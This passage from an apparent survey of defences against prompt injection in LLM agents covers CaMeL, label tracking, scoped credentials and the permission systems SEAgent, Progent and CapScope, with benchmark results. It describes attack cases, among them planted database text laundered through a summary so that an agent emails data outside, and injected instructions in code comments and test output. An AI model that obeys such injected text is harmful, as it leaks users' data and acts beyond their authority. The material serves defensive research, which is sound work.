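| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 therefore completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and gained no measurable security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks. They cite a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. So the argument for using CaMeL with the newest models depends on its guarantee against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

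*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because it writes a program, interprets it, sometimes rewrites it after an error and makes extra calls to the quarantined model. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids some wasted work by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, if a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, a model checker produces the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. This method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

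### Delegation, storage and summaries

A label prevents escalation only if it stays attached when text moves. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how delegation can remove the label, using three GPT-5.2 agents, each with CaMeL. A user asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The main agent's program fetched the records from a database agent, had them summarised and put the summary into a request to a notification agent. The summary included an instruction that an outsider had placed in the database. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email that sent the data to an outside address.

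Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is the same tool-to-user escalation that He and colleagues produced in coding agents, except that here every agent tracked labels internally. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents can pass one tool's result into a request to another agent, securing each agent separately can't secure a system that reads any untrusted data.

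Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The sender's interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool result out of the instruction. The variables keep their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives their contents. Multi-CaMeL stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against separately protected agents, but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. Its guarantee applies only when the agents form a tree in which each subagent has one parent, and doesn't cover agents that share a memory or write to each other freely.

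Labels can also be lost when text is stored. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a document to memory in one session and uses it in a report days later. A tracker that keeps labels only during a session can't connect the report to the document. The memory system therefore has to save each entry's label, and the harness has to restore that label when it loads the entry. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a strict version of this rule, in which anything a model writes after reading untrusted text stays untrusted and the model can't mark its own output as trusted.

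Each entry in a memory file needs its own label. With one label for the whole file, a single line copied from a web page would make all the user's own rules untrusted. The harness would also have to keep the copied line out of any system or user message, even if it normally loads the file into one. A context manifest could show which role a memory file receives, but only per-entry labels would show which lines the user wrote.

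Summaries of long sessions are harder to handle, because the combination rule makes a summary untrusted if any part of the conversation was. The harness then can't insert the summary as a user message, which is what Claude Code and Codex do. Fei and colleagues recommend keeping separate, authenticated copies of the user's messages. This fits the rule, because the copies stay trusted even when the summary is untrusted.

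### Labels that spread too far

Label creep is the gradual spread of restrictive labels. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), it can make agents unusable unless developers find safe, automatic ways to relax labels. The problem can be serious. The ordinary agent with label checks completed only 20% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%.

Labelling individual fields helps because a trusted date then stays trusted even when the email body beside it is untrusted. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that this depends on developers supplying accurate labels. Hiding text in variables helps too, but only when the planning model doesn't need to read it.

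A coding agent usually needs to read untrusted text. To repair a failing test, the model has to study the test report and the code, which may contain text from many authors. It can't make the repair without that text, but reading it makes the context untrusted. A practical policy could let the agent keep editing files inside the sandbox once its context is untrusted, and require approval only for uploads or installations. That would limit the damage an injection could do outside the project, but an outsider's text could still influence the code the agent writes.

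The labels also spread because a model's output can't be divided cleanly by source. A sentence may combine a user's request with a web page's claim, or the page may change which tool the agent calls without any of its words appearing in the call. The combination rule avoids the need to separate these influences, but it also marks harmless output as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues describe a less restrictive approach by Siddiqui and colleagues. It looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. If the untrusted page is not among them, the new answer can be trusted, because the model wrote it without receiving the page. Another defence, RTBAS, estimates influence from the model's attention or by asking a second model. *PACE* (2026) reports that RTBAS asks the user when its automatic screening can't decide.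 Such estimates can be wrong, so a system that relies on them loses some of the certainty that labels were meant to provide.

Cai and colleagues instead reconstruct influence after the agent has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for outside text that reappears in different words, and tests whether the agent would still have taken an action if neutral text had replaced the outside text. On their benchmark of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.928 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. They designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint detects, which favours their tool. The audit can't stop an action that has already happened, but it can help an investigator find the source.

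Even strict tracking has gaps. FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what someone could learn from the order of an agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because a stronger guarantee would block too many tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same work found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so its mathematical guarantee depends on better tracking than the current software provides.

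### Tasks that depend on outside instructions

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions it hasn't seen yet, such as a project's contributor guide. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the two-model pattern can't solve tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan while working, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Each task takes 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. Agents using defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer tasks, and some filters blocked the helpful instructions along with the malicious ones.

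*AgentDyn* used GPT-4o for its main comparison of defences, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL tends to reduce task completion less with stronger models. A stronger model can plan for more branches, but it can't plan for an action that nobody could foresee. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data.

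FIDES can handle some of these tasks by asking the quarantined model to choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. This works if the developer or planning model can list the acceptable actions in advance. A contributor guide may call for commands that are not on any list, and someone then has to decide whether to trust the guide.

### Who may raise a label

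Raising the integrity label of data is called endorsement. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a text before the planning model opens it. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise, reading the email would lead to ten approval prompts.

Endorsement therefore has the same trade-off as an allow rule. It saves the user nine decisions, but any instruction the user overlooked in the email would also become trusted. The user should at least see the whole text and its source before deciding. Costa and colleagues mention that software could instead raise a document's label after a prompt-injection detector clears it, but they warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee. Any attack the detector missed would be labeled as trusted.

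A program can raise labels more safely if it releases only a small, checkable value. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose a value such as a file path or a time interval, which trusted code then checks and approves for one particular use. Free text stays untrusted. In the package example, the program could take the path of the test-data folder from the documentation, check that the folder is inside the project, and release the path while keeping the sentence that contained it untrusted.

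*Agent libOS* (2026) takes a similar approach to confidential data. A user can permit one exact transfer, after which the permission expires and the data keeps its original label. The next transfer needs its own check, even if the agent sends the same file to the same place.

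## Limiting an agent's identity and permissions

A lost provenance label does less damage if the agent has few rights for an attacker to misuse. The harness limits those rights through execution permissions, and outside services limit them through the permissions granted to the agent's identity. Ordinary software enforces both limits, so neither depends on the model recognising an attack.

### Credentials for one agent and one task

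If the programmer gives the agent a personal access token for the code-hosting service, the service can't tell the agent's uploads from the programmer's, and it lets the agent do whatever that token allows the programmer to do. *RFC 8693*, a proposed internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a more limited arrangement. It extends OAuth, a widely used system for giving software access to accounts, so that a program can exchange one token for another. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the token can name both.

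To make the exchange, the agent's software sends an authorization server a token that represents the user and, optionally, one that represents the agent. It can also specify where the new token will be used and request particular rights there. The server determines what to grant and returns a token, preferably with an expiry time. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. The programmer's agent could receive a token that allows uploads to one branch for the next half hour, provided the hosting service defines a right that narrow.

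The standard allows narrow tokens but doesn't require them. A program that requests several rights at several services is asking for every right at every service. Asking for three rights at four services therefore covers twelve combinations, even if the task needs only four. Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens obtained with it, which is a good reason to give those tokens short lifetimes.

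A subagent can in turn exchange the main agent's token for one of its own. If $R_k$ is the set of rights after $k$ exchanges, delegation is safe only if

$$R_{k+1} \subseteq R_k$$

at every step. An authorization server can enforce this rule, but Jones and colleagues leave such policies to each deployment.

Their standard also has a field that can record the chain of agents behind a request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that deployments still record this chain inconsistently because no standard sets a common format. It proposes separate entries for the registered application, the user who authorised the action and the agent that carried it out. The proposal is an individual draft, so services are not obliged to follow it.

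With such entries in its log, the hosting service could show that a particular agent uploaded code for a particular programmer. An administrator could also cut off the agent without locking out the programmer. But the log wouldn't show whether the programmer or a stranger's web page prompted the upload. The token is valid in both cases, so an agent with a well-managed identity can still be a confused deputy.

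### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents, developed with more than 100 experts. Identity and privilege abuse is third. According to *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, a guide by the security firm Zealynx, this entry covers agents that share an identity across users, tools that inherit too many rights from the machine they run on, and chains of delegation that nobody audits. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends credentials limited by task and time, with separate authorisation for each action. PointGuard AI sells products that do this, so it has a commercial interest in recommending these remedies.

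The US standards institute NIST is considering a project on the same problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing identity standards to agents that companies run on their own systems. The project would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and tie its actions to its identity in the logs. It would also track where prompts and data came from, which identity standards alone don't do. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a later project.

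Much of the draft by Booth and colleagues consists of open questions, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to reduce the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST summarizes the comments and invites more on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). It has not yet decided whether to build a demonstration.

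In a post based on those comments, NIST says many of the difficulties have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right for shared accounts and credentials that last too long. Predicting which permissions an agent will need is harder. A payroll program needs the same permissions every month, while an agent's needs depend on the request and on what it finds along the way, so a permanent role would have to cover every task anyone might give the agent.

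### Limits on individual calls

A short-lived credential can still allow too much while it lasts. *AgentCap* (2026) tests a system that issues rights for a single task and checks each call against the state of the work. In one scenario, the system completed the task and blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler control, which limited only how long the rights lasted and how many calls the agent could make, let through eight calls before the allowance ran out.

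Limiting which tools an agent has can also be too coarse. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could control which tools the model received, but none blocked calls by default based on the specific values in them, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. Mellafe Zuvic added a check that did, and it blocked an unauthorised payout that LangChain ran by default. The check refused none of ten legitimate requests, but ten is too few to show how often it would wrongly refuse one.

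*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes that different sources should supply different parts of a permission. For example, a document might supply the text of a message without influencing who receives it. A model drafts the permission and a fixed checker validates it. The resulting permission can only narrow what the user has authorised.

### How SEAgent, Progent and CapScope decide

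SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built around their definition of escalation, depends on labels assigned to each tool in advance. The labels describe whether the tool reads, writes or executes, what kind of object it acts on, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to one another, and checks it against its rules before every tool call. The main rule against injection blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write or execute action if information from an unfiltered outside source could have led to it.

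A coding agent would often trigger this rule, because it reads outside documentation and then edits files and runs commands. Its owner could label those actions as low-sensitivity or write exceptions for them, but either choice would weaken the protection.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule permits. A model writes the first rules from the user's request. In the paper's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from a named sender, so the first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes a wider policy that includes reading email and posting to Slack.

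Progent must decide whether to accept such a proposal after the model has read outside text. It uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to compare the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ permits, Progent applies the new policy automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A policy that permits any new call needs approval, even if it also forbids calls that were allowed before. In the example, the wider policy needs approval, but a later change that restricts Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. If an injected instruction causes the model to add permission to send email, the solver detects the addition and the approver can refuse it.

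Organisations can also give Progent permanent rules that apply to every task. A task's policy can still permit a call that these rules don't mention, so an organisation has to explicitly forbid anything it wants to rule out. Shi and colleagues write that the permitted actions always lie within those the permanent rules allow, but their procedure doesn't guarantee this.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which limits the permissions of coding agents. Before the agent reads any file, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness checks this prediction and turns it into an authority ceiling, a limit that later text can't raise. Each agent then has its own list of permissions, stored where the model can't edit it.

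When the main agent delegates work, it also requests permissions for the subagent. The harness grants only those that fall within the ceiling:

$$C'' = \{\,c' \in C' \mid \exists c \in D:\ c' \preceq c\,\}$$

Here $C'$ is the set of requested permissions, $D$ is the ceiling and $C''$ is the set the subagent receives. The expression $c' \preceq c$ means that $c$ covers every action that $c'$ covers. So a permission to edit the whole source folder can become a permission to edit one file, but not the reverse.

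CapScope also separates what the main agent may do from what it may pass on. The main agent can be limited to reading while still giving a subagent permission to edit a source file. Another subagent can run the tests without being able to edit anything. Simply intersecting the agents' rights would leave these specialists almost powerless if the main agent had few tools.

| | SEAgent | Progent | CapScope |
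|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the limits | Labels and fixed rules | The user's request, then updates | The user's request and the file names |
| Action that no rule covers | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Wider limits during a task | By a user's exception | By approval | By approval |
| Separate limits for each agent | Through labels | Optional | Always |

### Results and costs

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero, and Progent reduced it from 39.9% to 1.0%. The one-point difference doesn't show that SEAgent is safer, because the two were tested under different conditions. Ji and colleagues used a model and human reviewers to label the benchmark's tools, whereas Shi and colleagues wrote no prohibitions by hand and approved every expansion of permissions automatically. On ASB, a second benchmark, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining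 failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

Most of Progent's protection came from its first policy, which the model wrote before the agent read any outside text. With updates switched off, that policy cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of proposed updates needed approval, although this figure doesn't measure how many prompts a user would see in a working day.

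*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on the grounds that correct and complete policies are hard to write, and that malicious tool results could lead an update to relax them. The solver addresses the second problem when someone reviews expansions, but not when the system approves them automatically. It can't address the first because it compares each policy only with the previous one, not with what the user wanted.

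How much SEAgent interferes with legitimate tasks depends on whether it has to carry information between requests. In tests without its memory component, it wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and 5.1% of those that used more. With memory switched on, its average correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% for an unprotected agent, which Ji and colleagues call no noticeable loss. The drop was larger on two-tool tasks, from 74.4% to 50%. In a separate test with several agents, SEAgent used about a third fewer tokens than the baseline on travel tasks and 39% fewer on mortgage tasks. The researchers had switched off its security rules for that test, so the reduction comes from how it selects memories.

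Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. The same four agents worked on every repair: one coordinated, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one verified the result. The researchers put an instruction for an unnecessary action in one of five locations the agents would read, such as a source comment or the test output, and ran each combination of repair and location three times.

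| Limits | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| General list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Task-specific policy shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The general list hardly helped, because it didn't forbid the ordinary project operations in the injected instructions. A policy written for the task did better, but it had to let every agent edit source files so that one of them could make the repair. CapScope gave that permission only to the agent that needed it.

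CapScope did not make the model better at resisting the attacker's instructions. The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. A model can therefore give outside text far too much instruction privilege and still lack the execution permission to act on it.

The protection more than doubled the mean running time. Some of the extra time came from agents that kept trying after a refusal. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which pulled the mean well above the median of 208 seconds. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling did not allow a necessary edit. In two others, the test-running agent found the right correction, but the workflow never passed it to the agent that could make it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time.

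These results come from one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, with 75 runs under each set of limits. Even if the runs were independent, three successes in 75 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The difference between 33 and 3 successes is too large to be due to chance, but larger projects could need permissions that are much harder to predict.

### A bound on later actions

The inclusion that Progent checks leads to a general bound. Let $A_t$ be the set of actions the harness permits at turn $t$, and let $u$ be the first turn in which the agent reads untrusted text. Suppose that the harness fixes $A_u$ before this text enters the context, and that from then on permissions can only stay the same or shrink:

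$$A_{t+1} \subseteq A_t \qquad \text{for every } t \geq u$$

Applying this one turn at a time gives

$$A_t \subseteq A_{t-1} \subseteq \cdots \subseteq A_{u+1} \subseteq A_u$$

If the harness runs an action only when it belongs to $A_t$, every action from turn $u$ onward belongs to $A_u$. Outside text may still influence which of those actions the agent takes, in what order and how often, but it can't add a new one. This holds even if relabelling raises the text to system level, because the argument doesn't depend on the text's role or how the model responds to it.

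An authority ceiling gives a similar result under a weaker condition. If the harness fixes a ceiling $K$ before turn $u$ and keeps $A_t \subseteq K$ for every agent, all later actions lie in $K$. The permitted set may grow within $K$ from one turn to the next, as when a read-only main agent starts a subagent that can edit.

SEAgent meets the stricter condition within a single request if all its rules are prohibitions. Its information-flow graph only grows during the request, and new links can trigger more prohibitions but can't lift any.

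Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test and upload the fix to its own branch, then guides the work over five turns. Without a ceiling, the sandbox initially permits four actions: reading project files, running tests, editing source files and editing test files. With a ceiling, the harness determines from the request that the agent will also need to upload to the fix's branch, so the sandbox permits five actions from the start.

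| Turn | What the agent does | Permitted without a ceiling | Permitted with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outlines a plan from the request alone | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | Runs the tests and reads its first untrusted text | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Reads a package's documentation and asks to install an add-on | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | Corrects the source file | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | Uploads the fix | 10 | 3 |

Without the ceiling, the programmer stores an allow rule in turn 3 that covers two actions, installing the add-on and installing any other package. In turn 5, the programmer stores the broad upload rule from the earlier example, which adds four kinds of upload. The agent now has ten permitted actions.

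With the ceiling, the harness refuses the installation. It withdraws permission to edit test files once the fault turns out to be in the source, and permission to edit source files once the correction is finished. Here $u = 2$ and $A_u$ contains five actions, so nothing the agent reads from turn 2 onward can give it a sixth. Five of the ten actions in the other column are never available to it.

The ceiling makes the agent slightly less restricted at first, because it has to cover the whole task and so can include permissions well before the agent needs them. In turn 2, for example, an instruction in the test report could make the agent upload to the fix's branch too early, while the agent without a ceiling would still have to ask for permission.

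### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound limits which actions the agent can take, but a permitted action can still do harm. In the example, "editing source files" counts as one action, whether the agent makes the correct repair or adds a hidden back door. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, and attacks that change only what the agent writes to the user.

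A bound helps little if $A_u$ is already too wide. If the programmer had stored the broad upload rule a month earlier, the agent would have started with permission for all four kinds of upload, and freezing its permissions would have preserved them. In the CapScope experiment, the shared task policy was complete before the agents read any injected text and never grew afterwards. It therefore satisfied the condition, but the attack still went ahead in 33 of 75 runs.

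The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope also stayed within the ceiling. According to Bouras and colleagues, such cases arise when a subagent receives more permissions than its part of the work needs, or when injected text influences the subtask that the main agent writes and therefore the subtask's permissions. A ceiling for the whole task needs to be combined with narrow limits on any agent that reads outside text.

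The bound also allows any combination of permitted actions, including copying a secret from the project files to the uploaded branch. Rules against specific combinations can help, and *AgentCap* blocked both forbidden pairs in its test of such rules. Tracking confidentiality labels would cover combinations that nobody thought to list.

Some actions also trigger others that the harness never checks. Running a test suite executes the project's code, which an outsider may have written, and that code can attempt actions the agent isn't permitted to take. Bouras and colleagues therefore also recommend sandboxing each process. Narrow credentials help too, because the hosting service checks the token no matter which program presents it. If the token allows uploads only to the fix's branch, a malicious test that obtains it still can't overwrite the main branch.

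Each new session needs a new $A_u$, but the harness may load memory and project instructions before anyone types a request. If it sets the limits after loading them, text that an outsider planted earlier can influence what the agent is allowed to do. CapScope calculates a new ceiling for each session before it loads project files, and gives the predicting model only the request and the file names. An outsider who contributes to the project could still try to influence the prediction through a file name, which the experiment did not test.

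An agent can also lose its trusted starting point within one conversation. Fei and colleagues found that Progent mistook a compaction summary for the user's message. Proving that a policy can only narrow doesn't help if an attacker's text shaped the initial policy. Credentials are easier to confine to a session than text is. *AgentCap* reports that its system rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated rights or reuse them in unrelated sessions, but a stored instruction can still prompt the agent to request new rights each time the harness loads it.

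Finally, users sometimes need to widen an agent's rights halfway through a task. In Progent's email example, the agent can't even begin the work until someone approves more permissions, because the user's request doesn't say what the work is. If the user approves additional sets of actions $G_1, \ldots, G_k$ after turn $u$, the bound becomes

$$A_t \subseteq A_u \cup G_1 \cup \cdots \cup G_k$$

The narrower those additions are, the more protection remains. If the repair in the worked example needs the add-on, approving that one installation raises the bound from five actions to six. A stored rule for all installations would raise it to seven, and the seventh is permission to install anything. The model requesting approval has also already read outside text, so the harness should show the user the exact command and offer to approve only that. Bouras and colleagues switched approvals off in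 their experiment, and expect that large refactorings and long-running jobs may need approvals more often than their small repairs would have.
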